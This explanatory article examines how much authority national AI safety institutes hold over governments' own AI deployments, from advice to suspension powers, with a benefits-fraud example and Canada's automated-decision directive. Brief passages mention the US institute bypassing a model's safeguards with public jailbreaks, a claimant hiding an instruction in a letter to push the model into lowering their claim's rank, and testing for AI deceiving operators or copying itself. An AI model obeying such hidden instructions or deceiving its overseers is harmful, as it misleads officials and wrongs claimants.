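# Advisory and binding powers for national AI safety institutes over government use of AI

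## AI safety institutes and the government systems they might review

AI safety institutes are government bodies whose technical staff test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and study its risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in the autumn of 2023, and the international network of such bodies now has ten members. The institutes are best known for their work on models built by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The same governments also use AI in their own offices to sort applications, summarise case files or pick out tax returns for inspection, but the institutes mostly have no say in that use. A department can ask its country's institute for advice but does not have to follow it.

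An institute's authority over such systems could range from a right to comment to a power to switch a system off. Governments have tried most forms of this authority, though usually with other reviewers, such as cybersecurity agencies, digital offices, privacy regulators and accident investigators.

### Origins and common traits

In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with about £100 million in funding, to build the state's expertise in the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. By September it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a permanent successor, the AI Safety Institute, on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter from Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, to a House of Lords committee. The institute opened on 2 November, the second day of an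 international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

The UK's AI Safety Institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three jobs, which were to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic research on safety, and pass information between governments, companies and researchers. An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do and how well its safeguards hold. The early tests were to cover help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the security of the system itself, and signs that a system might escape human control, for example by deceiving its operators or copying itself.

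DSIT said the institute was "not a regulator". Its evaluations would not be pass/fail tests, and it would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release one. The old taskforce had also looked for new uses of AI in the public sector, but DSIT kept that work as a policy function within the department instead of passing it to the institute. As a result, the people who tested advanced AI and the people who brought AI into government worked in separate teams from the start.

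The same week, on 1 November 2023, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) that the American institute would sit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. The institute would help develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and provide places where researchers could run tests. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) describes what followed. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. That November the institute published a test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, cyberattack, software and AI development, and safeguards. The testers found the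 model more capable than its predecessor in every area, and they bypassed its built-in safeguards with publicly available "jailbreaks", prompts that lead a model to give answers it should refuse. The institute published its results for OpenAI's o1 on 18 December, thirteen days after the company had released the full model. Both companies took part voluntarily, and each decided when to release its models.

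Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and put more emphasis on national security and crime. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. It remains small, with a budget of $10 million a year according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

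Japan set up its institute in February 2024, and Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre that May. Canada, France, South Korea, Australia and Kenya also belong to the network. It dates from 2024 and includes the European Union (AI Security Institute, 2026). In December 2025 its members dropped "safety" from the name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

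The standard description of these bodies comes from *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. The paper compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that all three were government bodies built around technical staff, had a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and had no regulatory powers. The comparison covers only these three institutes in their first year, and Araujo, Fort and Guest present it as a simplified snapshot. It still fits well as a description of what the founders intended.

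Araujo and colleagues also thought the institutes had benefited from these limits. Small teams of specialists could move fast and recruit well-known researchers because they avoided work such as allocating budgets or distributing welfare, which needs heavier procedure to be fair and transparent. They offer this as opinion, and they had no institute with wider duties to compare. It is still directly relevant to government AI, because a body that reviewed a welfare department's systems would move towards the kind of work that the founders had kept away from the institutes.

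"No regulatory powers" in that finding means no power over companies, which is separate from power over public agencies. *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World* (Sridhar, 2024) contrasts the voluntary model of the British, American and Japanese institutes with the EU's AI Office, which can investigate breaches of the EU's AI Act, demand information from the firms that supply models and impose sanctions. None of these powers would by itself let an institute tell a ministry to postpone a system. A government could also let its institute halt a ministry's project without giving it any authority over private firms, since ministers can often arrange matters between their own departments by instruction, while binding a company generally takes a statute.

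### A company's model and an agency's deployment

A model is the trained system that a company builds and offers to many customers. When an institute tests a model, it examines what anyone with access could do with it, including a criminal or a hostile state. A government deployment is an AI system that a public agency uses in its own work, whether bought or built. It may contain a model that an institute has already tested, but the agency adds its own data, staff who act on the output, and a legal power to grant or refuse something. The people affected usually cannot choose another provider. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for the British parliament, describes a corresponding split among researchers. Technical work has typically tried to make systems reliable and secure before release, while other researchers hold that safety depends on both what the model can do and where and how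 people use the system.

Suppose a benefits department buys a general-purpose model that an institute has tested thoroughly. The model gives no useful help with weapons, resists jailbreaks and shows no sign of deceiving its operators. The department connects it to its files and has it rank 100,000 claims, about 2,000 of them fraudulent, by likelihood of fraud. Staff investigate the top 5,000 and find 1,200 of the fraudulent claims. The department may well count this as a success, since it caught 60 per cent of the fraud by investigating 5 per cent of the claims. But it also investigated 3,800 honest people, about three in four of those the model picked out. The harm is modest if they only get a letter asking for a payslip, but if the department uses a legal power to suspend payment until the inquiry ends, some of them will miss their rent.

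The two cases involve the same model with the same error rate. They differ only in a rule about payments, which no test for dangerous abilities would examine. Such a test also would not show that past investigations had concentrated on certain districts, so that the files make honest claimants there look suspect, or that busy caseworkers treat a high rank as proof.

A model that does badly in the institute's tests may also do little harm in practice. For example, a determined user might be able to talk it into giving forbidden answers, but this may matter little in a closed office tool with no outside users. Some of the weaknesses the institute tests for are still relevant to a benefits office. Claimants write part of what goes into the files, and one of them could hide an instruction in a letter telling the model to move the claim down the list. Specialists in attacking models will think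 of that sooner than a benefits office will, which is much of the reason to involve the institute's staff.

DSIT's founding paper for the British institute left it some room to review government systems. The paper included narrow systems in the institute's scope if they had high potential for harm, anticipated some evaluations of social effects after a system was in use, and listed technical support for other parts of government as a possible activity. These provisions allow the institute to act without requiring departments to bring their systems to it. In practice, according to Rough, the institute's primary role is to test new types of model before and after release.

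The American mandate focuses more on industry. On its page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial systems. Its duties include making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessing foreign models, including for possible backdoors. The centre also works with the defence, energy and homeland security departments on evaluation methods. NIST does not list reviewing the systems that federal agencies use among the centre's duties.

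### Who decides on a deployment

In most governments, the agency that will run an AI system decides whether to use it. A project team writes a case for the system and often completes an impact assessment, a structured record of the system's purpose, risks and planned safeguards. The team is normally assessing its own project. An accountable official then approves the project and accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. In Britain, the most senior civil servant in a department answers to Parliament for its spending, and a named senior official usually answers for each large project. These officials know the service and the law behind it, but few can judge a technical claim about a model, and they may have little to rely on besides the supplier's assurances.

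Some agencies also have a chief AI officer, who keeps track of the agency's systems and checks them against its rules. In 2024, the White House budget office told US federal agencies to appoint one. The officer works more closely with the technology than the accountable official does, but reports to the same agency head and often must promote AI as well as control it.

A central agency is a budget, digital or cabinet office that sets rules for other departments or controls their money. It can stop a project by withholding funds, even if nobody has shown that the AI is unsafe. This works on projects that need new money, but is less effective when a department pays from its existing budget or switches on an AI feature in software it already owns. Britain's Cabinet Office is a central agency, and in July 2026 it took on both the lead on AI adoption across the civil service and responsibility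 for the AI Security Institute, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The institute is now closer to the officials who steer departments' use of AI, but the listed changes don't give it power over any department's system.

Auditors and privacy regulators mostly get involved later. Public auditors, such as Britain's National Audit Office and the US Government Accountability Office, examine how agencies spent money and whether a programme worked, and they report to the legislature. Privacy regulators can often go further and order an agency to stop using personal data unlawfully, but many of their cases start with a complaint or a breach. In the benefits example, either body might well uncover the wrongful suspensions, but probably months after the first missed rent payment. Their authority is also limited to their subject, and a system can rank claims badly even if it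 handles personal data lawfully and stays within budget.

An institute could join this sequence by advising the accountable official before approval, giving the central agency a test result on which funding depends, or examining a live system after something has gone wrong. Early advice is easy to follow because the department has not yet signed a contract or retrained its staff, but there may be little to test beyond a plan. A later reviewer can see the system at work, but by then the department has invested money and reputation in it.

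### What counts as effective review

Review is effective if it leads agencies to change or stop risky deployments, does not needlessly delay sound ones, and leaves a record that outsiders can use to check both. The number of assessments or published recommendations shows how active a reviewer is but is little evidence of whether its reviews are effective.

Changing a deployment will usually matter more than stopping it. In the benefits example, a good reviewer would probably accept the ranking but ask for a rule that no payment stops until a caseworker has checked the evidence. It might also ask for a trial in one region to measure how many honest claimants the system picks out. If the department adopts the rule and goes ahead, the review has worked, even though a count of blocked projects would not include it.

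The condition about delay keeps a reviewer from looking successful simply by holding up every project, which would prevent every harmful deployment but also every useful one. If a sound system would clear a backlog of claims, people wait longer for their money while the reviewer deliberates. Finding out whether a system is sound takes some time, and a review that finds no fault is not necessarily a waste of it. Delay becomes needless when a low-risk system waits in the same queue as a dangerous one, or when the reviewer asks for evidence that could not change its advice.

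The effect of a review is hard to observe because agencies drop or redesign projects for many reasons, including budget cuts, a change of minister and bad press. A reviewer may claim credit for a decision that the agency had already made. A reviewer's influence may also go unrecorded if an agency that expects a hard review quietly fixes a system beforehand or never proposes it. The most convincing evidence is a dated record of what the agency planned, what the reviewer objected to, and what the agency then put into service. Only later records of complaints, errors and incidents can show whether the systems that passed review deserved to pass.

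## The degrees of authority between advice and a power to stop

Many reviewers can do more than advise but still cannot stop a system. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for grading countries' AI policies, grades oversight bodies on a range from no distinct legal authority to broad powers of investigation and direct enforcement. The grades also count a body's independence from politicians and companies, even though an independent body may have no power to give orders.

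Reviewers fall into seven steps when ranked only by what they can require of an agency. From weakest to strongest, the steps are published guidance, advice on request, compulsory referral with non-binding advice, a duty to comply or explain, clearance before launch or funding, binding orders to fix a system, and the power to suspend a running system. A reviewer with a stronger power does not always hold the weaker ones. A privacy regulator, for instance, may be able to halt an agency's use of data even if it had no right to clear the system before launch.

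### A benefits agent that suspends payments

Suppose a benefits agency wants to use an AI agent, a system that acts by itself instead of only giving staff a score or a text, to read each claimant's file and suspend any payment it classifies as suspicious. The agency tests the agent on old cases in which investigators have already established the truth. The agent suspends 1,000 payments, 280 of them by mistake. The agency considers 28 per cent tolerable because claimants can appeal.

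A reviewer then breaks the same test down by group. The agent was wrong in 160 of the 800 suspensions of claimants with steady wages, or 20 per cent. It was wrong in 120 of the 200 suspensions of claimants with irregular hours, or 60 per cent, probably because it treated ordinary changes in weekly pay as undeclared income. The reviewer wants a caseworker to confirm each suspension of a claimant with irregular hours before the money stops. This would take staff time and delay savings the minister has already announced, so the agency would rather launch as planned.

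### Guidance, advice and referral

Published guidance describes good practice for all agencies, and its publisher does not examine any particular system. The Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), for example, suggests that governments "should also consider oversight mechanisms for high-risk settings", such as review bodies or advisory committees. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency warns other agencies not to treat its impact assessment tool as authorising any use of AI, and reminds them that they are responsible for their own decisions. Such guidance might well recommend testing error rates for each group. The benefits agency could ignore it and launch, and probably nobody outside it would learn of the 60 per cent. If the errors did come to light, the official who approved the agent would be accountable for them.

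A reviewer that gives advice on request examines an actual system, but only if the agency asks. Most AI safety institutes have this degree of authority over government deployments. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, Australia's institute will support ministers, agencies and regulators with its findings, while agencies and regulators remain responsible for harms in their own fields. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found no national safety institute with enforcement powers in the jurisdictions it covered, which did not include the United States or China. The only evaluation body that could act on its findings was the EU's AI Office, whose powers apply to companies.

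If the benefits agency asks for advice, it learns about the 60 per cent but may still ignore the report and launch. It may also decide not to ask, and an agency confident in a flawed system has little reason to. The approving official answers for the outcome in either case, though a written warning will make the decision harder to defend.

Under compulsory referral, a rule names the systems that an agency must submit to the reviewer, and the agency usually has to wait for the advice. In 2022 New South Wales became the first Australian state to require internal assessments of public-sector AI projects, with external review of those above set risk thresholds, according to iTnews' *Data and Digital Ministers agree to national AI framework*. The national framework two years later only encouraged other governments to consider such reviews. Australia's federal AI Review Committee also gives non-binding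 advice on high-risk uses, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *About the AI Review Committee*.

The benefits agency would now have to hand over the agent and hear about the irregular-hours group before launch. It could then launch the agent the next morning without changing anything or replying to the reviewer. The official who approved the launch would still be responsible for the wrongful suspensions, and could no longer claim ignorance.

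### Comply or explain

Under comply or explain, the agency must also either follow the recommendation or give reasons for refusing, usually in public. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent American body, has this kind of authority over the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites. The case resembles AI in government because the department both runs the sites and regulates their safety, and the board's task is to give the Secretary of Energy "independent analysis, advice, and recommendations" (DNFSB, *Enabling Legislation*, 2016). *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for overseeing a government-led effort to build very capable AI, distinguishes the board from purely advisory bodies because the department must give it access and respond to its recommendations, but need not accept them.

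The US Secretary of Energy has 45 days after a recommendation from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) appears in the Federal Register to accept or reject it, in whole or in part (Department of Energy, *Interface with the DNFSB*). In September 2019 the board had to press the department for a formal answer about safety defects it saw at the Pantex plant in Texas (ExchangeMonitor, *DNFSB Demands DOE Formally Accept or Reject Pantex Safety Recommendations*, 2019). Later that month the department rejected a recommendation to protect workers at its Savannah River tritium facilities from fires, explosions and other accidents (Leone, *DOE Dismisses DNFSB Recommendation on Savannah River Tritium Safety*, 2019). In a dispute over the department's nuclear safety rules, the Secretary sent Congress a report giving the final decision and the reasons for it (Department of Energy, 2021).

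The benefits agency would have to add the caseworker check or explain why it was prepared to suspend payments with a 60 per cent error rate. It could still launch. The official would remain accountable for the result, but would also have signed a justification that a legislator or a claimant's lawyer could challenge. The agency might offer only a sentence about "operational needs", so the duty works better if it requires the agency to respond to the actual finding and give a decision on each recommendation.

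### Clearance before launch or funding

Under clearance, a project cannot start, or cannot receive its money, until the reviewer agrees, whereas at all the weaker steps the agency may go ahead without addressing the reviewer's concerns. American agencies face such a rule when they want to collect information from the public through forms or surveys. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, an agency must first check its own proposal, consider public comments and obtain approval from the director of the White House budget office. The director decides whether the agency needs the information to do its job and whether it will be of practical use, and the agency may not carry out a collection the director finds unnecessary.

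Under a similar rule for AI, the benefits agency would have to satisfy the reviewer before letting the agent suspend anyone's payment. It could add the caseworker check, propose another safeguard or drop the project. If the rule covered only systems that make decisions, the agency might not need approval to use the agent just to flag files for staff. The two bodies would now share responsibility, with the agency answering for how it ran the agent and the reviewer answering for a bad approval or for fraud that continued while it refused approval without good reason.

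A clearance rule also has to define what the reviewer may judge. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes letting a safety board approve or refuse very large training runs and certain internal uses of a model, but limiting the board to technical safety as far as possible and leaving strategy to others. A reviewer with that limit could refuse the benefits agent because of its error rate, but not because the reviewer thought the government was too hard on claimants. The line is harder to draw when the question is how many wrongful suspensions are acceptable, because no test can settle that.

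Another weakness of clearance is that it happens at one moment. The supplier may update the model a month after launch, or the agency may connect the agent to a new database. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) reviewed the literature and interviewed civil servants. They found that public bodies mostly rely on separate compliance units and occasional approvals, while agents need continuous supervision. For policing, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) recommends an independent body with authority to decide when there is enough evidence to use general-purpose AI, and argues that this authority must continue after deployment.

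### Orders to fix and powers to suspend

Under a binding order to fix, the reviewer names a fault in a system already in use and sets a deadline by which the agency must correct it. Directives from the federal cybersecurity agency bind American civilian agencies in this way. The system usually keeps running while the agency fixes it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives an example from the regulation of companies. In 2023 the American road safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas over their automatic steering feature, but the recall consisted of a software update that added driver alerts and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road.

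If the reviewer ordered the benefits agency to introduce a caseworker check within 30 days, the agency would have to comply. It could still choose which staff to use, challenge the order if the law allowed, or switch the agent off to avoid the expense. Until the deadline, the agent could keep suspending benefits for people with irregular hours. The agency would be responsible for carrying out the order, and the reviewer for choosing the right remedy. If hurried caseworkers confirmed whatever the agent proposed, claimants would be no better off even though the agency had complied.

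A power to suspend lets a reviewer halt a running system before anyone has agreed on a fix. After two fatal crashes, the American aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, on preliminary evidence and before any finding of cause. Airlines could fly it again only after completing a set list of corrections, which the regulator issued in November 2020. Perez uses the case to show that a power to stop needs rules about who may use it, what evidence they need, what the operator must repair and who decides that service may resume. The evidence required can greatly affect which cases the power covers. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown of an intelligent information service, but only to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, so a missed benefit payment would probably not qualify.

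The rules also have to prevent harm after a system is halted. Perez gives the example of an oil train that its crew had parked for the night in 2013. Firefighters shut down the locomotive that supplied its air brakes, and the train rolled into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. In the benefits case, the reviewer could issue a binding order to turn the agent off that evening, although the agency could continue with human investigators. If the order covered only the agent, people whose payments it had already suspended would remain without money. The reviewer would also need to order the agency to restore those payments or have caseworkers examine them within days. The reviewer would be accountable for the decision to halt, including any fraud that the agent would have caught, and the agency would be accountable for its substitute procedure.

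Powers to stop an AI system are rare in AI law. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop a system or service in only seven. He also used two language models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm. In 972 of them, nothing stopped the system. A stop was possible in principle but absent in 632 of those cases, and 506 of the 632 lacked legal or institutional authority rather than technology. The last figure is a weak guide to government deployments because the incidents come from the whole economy and Perez counted deepfakes and similar content on online platforms as legal gaps, which raises the total. In a government case Perez cites, American courts kept using COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, for years after critics had documented its errors and racial skew, and no institution was responsible for reviewing or withdrawing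 it.

### Features that matter as much as the step

Two reviewers at the same step can differ greatly in strength, depending especially on who triggers the review, what the reviewer may see, what happens if it misses its deadline, who can override it, and whether it publishes the result.

If the agency triggers the review, it may be able to avoid one by describing its system favourably. According to the Digital Transformation Agency, agencies using the Australian assessment tool choose their own overall rating for residual risk. A benefits agency that sincerely believed appeals would correct most errors could rate its AI agent as medium risk, and a reviewer that saw only high-risk systems would never see it. A rule based on plain facts, such as whether a system can stop a payment without human approval, leaves less room for this.

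Access determines whether a reviewer can find the fault. A reviewer that received only the agency's summary would see an error rate of 28 per cent and might clear the agent, while even an adviser with no binding power would find the 60 per cent if it had the individual test results. Britain's AI Security Institute cannot compel the companies whose models it tests to disclose such material, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The American nuclear board has much less formal power than a licensing authority but much better access. Under the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023), the Secretary of Energy must generally give it "prompt and unfettered access" to sites, staff and information, whatever risk category the department has assigned to a facility. Congress strengthened the wording in 2019.

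The rule for missed deadlines determines who is harmed by a slow review. If the American budget office does not answer a request for a survey or form within 60 days, the agency may infer approval, but may then collect the information for at most one year, whereas an ordinary approval can last up to three. This protects agencies from an indefinite wait without treating a missed deadline as full approval. If a missed deadline meant refusal instead, claimants would be protected from an unexamined agent, but a reviewer could block a project without giving a reason. For the benefits agent, the better default probably depends on how much damage a launch could do before anyone corrected it.

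An override lets a higher or separate authority set aside the reviewer's decision. Clearance amounts to little more than advice if the head of the benefits agency can do this alone, but if only the cabinet can, the agency will hesitate to take up ministers' time. The American law on information collection lets independent multi-member commissions void a refusal by majority vote, but they must explain the vote, and it is valid for only three years. In an emergency, the same law lets an agency head ask for a faster decision if, for example, the normal procedure would probably cause public harm. A collection approved this way can run for at most 180 days. An override that must be explained and has an end date weakens a reviewer's authority less than an open-ended exemption does.

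Publication lets people outside government put pressure on an agency that the reviewer cannot compel. Claimants with irregular hours would benefit from knowing the error rate before their first appeal. The agency may have good reason to withhold the signs of fraud that the agent looks for, but it can release error rates without revealing those signs. Publication rules may still leave much of the argument between a reviewer and an agency hidden. The American budget office must publish its refusals and its instructions to make substantial changes, with reasons. Even so, Congress and the public generally cannot see disagreements between the office and agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information* (2021). One likely reason is that the two sides settle many disputes before the office makes a formal decision.

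### Formal power and actual influence

The seven steps describe formal power, or what a reviewer may lawfully require. Influence is the difference the reviewer makes to what agencies do. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) draw this distinction for hierarchies in general in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority", and argue that real authority depends on who has the information.

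"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" models a subordinate who proposes a project and a superior who may overrule it. The superior learns enough to judge the options with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the project she prefers. An uninformed one approves whatever an informed subordinate suggests, because she expects it, on average, to be better than doing nothing. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If a reviewer understands 20 per cent of the systems it receives and agencies understand 90 per cent of them, the reviewer decides 20 per cent of cases and the agencies effectively decide 72 per cent. In the remaining 8 per cent, neither side knows enough and no project goes ahead.

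The superior's expected gain is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*, minus the effort of becoming informed. *B* is what she gains from her preferred project, and *α*, between 0 and 1, is the share of that gain she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. When the two want similar things, *α* is close to 1 and she loses little by approving automatically. She loses much more when their aims differ, as when an agency wants quick savings and a reviewer wants few wrongful suspensions. Aghion and Tirole also show that a subordinate with different aims may tell a superior less if she has the power to overrule him. This is a theory, not a study of safety reviewers, who may also refuse a project because they do not understand it. But it explains how a reviewer can have a veto and little control, particularly with too many cases or too little time.

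Advice that ministers always follow is the reverse case. Schwab and colleagues interviewed a Japanese expert who said that companies and others understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". Such advice may have as much effect as a binding order, but it still ranks as advice on the scale because an agency could lawfully refuse it. A new minister could also end the custom without changing any law. A perfect record of acceptance may also mislead, since a reviewer can achieve one by recommending only what ministers already want. It would be much better evidence of influence if the benefits agency gave up its announced savings to pay for caseworkers than if it agreed to reword a letter.

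A veto that ministers always waive is formally a clearance power but works like advice. It may even be weaker than a comply-or-explain rule if the minister can waive it without giving reasons. The delay and the embarrassment of overruling an expert body might still matter a little, but an agency that expects a waiver has no need to change its system.

A high approval rate is different, because the reviewer is the one agreeing. The American budget office receives 4,000 to 5,000 requests a year from agencies that want to collect information, and it approves the vast majority, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is about 16 to 20 each working day, so officials may be approving many that they have barely read. It is equally possible that most forms are harmless, or that agencies correct their proposals beforehand because they know the office can refuse. The approval rate alone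 doesn't show which explanation is right. Comparing first drafts with the approved versions would be more informative.

If systems are cleared by default after 30 days, the reviewer can block only those it finishes reviewing in time. Suppose it can complete ten reviews a month and agencies send it forty. If it does not know which ten are the most dangerous, the benefits agent has a three in four chance of starting work unexamined. For the thirty systems it does not reach, the reviewer has only a right to know that they exist. An agency could also leave the reviewer too little time by supplying the individual test results on day 29. Pausing the deadline until the reviewer has the evidence it requested would prevent this, and having default approvals expire after a short period would bring the unexamined systems back for review.

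## Which deployments a reviewer sees, and what it can find out

Even a reviewer with the power to shut down any government system can influence only the deployments it knows about and object only to the faults it can find. Much therefore depends on the referral trigger, the rule that determines which deployments must go to the reviewer and when, and on how much of a system's inner workings the reviewer can examine.

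In Ontario, Canada, a ministry that wants to use AI assesses the risks itself and sends a completed workbook to a steering committee for endorsement. This procedure covers projects that a ministry proposes, but not an employee who opens a chatbot in a browser. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), provincial staff visited 400 AI websites between April and August 2025, and Microsoft's security software rated 244 of them unsafe. The one approved chatbot accounted for about 6 per cent of staff's use of popular generative AI sites.

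### What sends a system to review

Under a risk-score trigger, the agency answers a set of questions, and the total score determines whether a reviewer gets involved. A score can combine several features, so a system that reads sensitive files but only sorts mail can rank below one that refuses visas. Canada's federal government uses this method, and Australia's uses a similar rating of residual risk.

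A trigger based on type of use lists functions, such as deciding who gets a benefit or recognising faces, and covers every system that performs one of them. The EU's public register of high-risk systems and the American category of "high-impact" AI largely work this way. An agency will find it harder to dispute a list than to adjust a score in its favour. But a list treats trivial and serious uses of the same function alike, and it misses uses that officials did not foresee.

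Cost is the easiest trigger to check, because a finance official can verify a price more reliably than a claim about risk. Britain's DSIT told a parliamentary committee that it would strengthen its spending controls around high-risk AI, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. But price is a poor guide to harm. A cost trigger misses AI features in software that a department already owns, and it may flag an expensive system that only forecasts demand for office space.

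Some governments let the agency decide which deployments are risky or unfamiliar enough to refer, so a confident agency may never refer any, just as it may never request advice when advice is optional.

Under each of these rules, the agency supplies the facts. It answers the questions that determine the score, decides whether a tool "supports" a decision or only tidies a file, and chooses whether to buy a system in one contract or several small ones. Even an honest agency can get these facts wrong, because a project team often knows little about a product it has bought, and people who have worked on a system for a year tend to think well of it.

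A reviewer can reduce the harm from wrong risk ratings by examining some of the systems that agencies did not refer. Suppose agencies rate 300 systems a year as low-risk, and 15 of those ratings are badly wrong. A reviewer that picks 30 of the 300 at random has about a four in five chance of catching at least one of the 15. It would still miss most of them, but agencies would have a reason to rate carefully, and the reviewer would learn roughly how often the ratings are wrong.

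### Canada's directive, step by step

Canada has the best-documented trigger of this kind. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* dates from 2019 and applies to systems that departments have bought or developed since April 2020. The secretariat is a central agency that serves the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee in charge of spending and administration.

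The department first has to work out whether the directive covers its system. It does if the system makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that produce a fraud score or summarise an applicant's file, even if an officer takes the final decision, and pilots whose results affect real people. The directive does not cover spam filters or programs that apply a legal rule requiring no judgement, such as a minimum age. It binds about 97 institutions. Few public bodies make more decisions about people's money than the Canada Revenue Agency, but the directive does not bind it because of the agency's founding statute.

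The department then fills in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about consultation and safeguards, worth up to 77. Questions about data are worth the most risk points (55), followed by questions about effects on people (52). If the department gets at least 80 per cent of the points for safeguards, the tool reduces the system's risk score by 15 per cent. The final score, as a share of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels applies to the system. The requirements below are those in force before the secretariat amended the directive in June 2025.

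| Impact level | Share of maximum score | Outside experts | Approval before launch | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or none) | 0–25% | None | None | May be automatic |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one | None | May be automatic |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one | Head of the department | Must be human |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two | Treasury Board | Must be human |

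Small differences in the answers can change which safeguards apply. A system with 90 risk points scores 53 per cent and lands at Level III. If the department also claims 62 of the 77 points for safeguards, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and the system drops to Level II. The team's account of its own safeguards has then removed two of the stronger ones: the head of the department no longer has to approve the system, and a human no longer has to take the final decision.

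Not knowing an answer can have the same effect. The secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for something it cannot confirm, but for questions about risk it can understate the risk. If the team behind the 90-point system could not answer questions worth 10 of those points, perhaps because the supplier had not described its training data, the system would score 47 per cent and again fall to Level II.

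Peer review is meant to catch such errors. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, published in January 2025, the reviewer first checks the answers against the evidence and should not continue until the department has dealt with any discrepancy. But only systems at Level II or above need peer review, so a department that wrongly places its system at Level I avoids the review that would have exposed the mistake.

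The department also chooses the reviewer, who may come from a university, a company, a non-governmental organisation or another part of government. Staff of an AI safety institute could serve as reviewers. The guide treats payment for a review as a possible conflict of interest but allows it if the department documents the arrangement. It suggests setting aside one to three months. The reviewer reads the documentation, has access to the model "where possible", and need not reproduce the department's test results. The department drafts a response, and the official in charge of the programme considers the review and the response before launch.

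The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary of it, before the system goes live. The guide only encourages the department to publish its response, so readers may learn what an expert objected to but not what the department did about it. The expert's review is advisory at every level. The only outside clearance is the Treasury Board's approval at Level IV, and few systems are likely to score above the 75 per cent threshold for that level. An undated draft, the Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, would have gone further by requiring a central review board to approve every system at Level II or above.

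It is hard to tell how well departments comply, because nobody has published how many systems the directive covers. Departments must publish their impact assessments, but The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, written no later than mid-2024, counted only 18. In November 2025 the government released a register of 409 AI systems in 42 organisations. Comparing the two figures would exaggerate the shortfall, because the register includes many systems that are still in development or are not used in decisions about people.

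The way officials built the register suggests that they did not know either. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, they assembled it from impact assessments, freedom-of-information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and lists of personal data holdings. A working referral system would already have given them most of this information. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), officials proposed to "increase and verify" compliance. A senior official would sign a report on each system before launch, and the secretariat would monitor departments and publish a yearly summary. The June 2025 amendments made senior officials more accountable, and the secretariat now says its chief information officer's staff oversee compliance.

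### Disclosure without enforcement

A reviewer could use public registers and statements to find systems that no agency had referred to it. How well this works depends on whether agencies complete them, and in most countries agencies face no penalty if they don't.

Britain published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for public bodies to describe their algorithmic tools, in November 2021. By January 2025 the official website held only 33 records, according to LBC's *Out-of-date government IT systems ‘hampering public sector adoption of AI’*, an article on the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025). Computer Weekly's *DSIT permanent secretary says more AI transparency needed* reports that DSIT's most senior official admitted to the same committee of MPs that "there's more to do on transparency".

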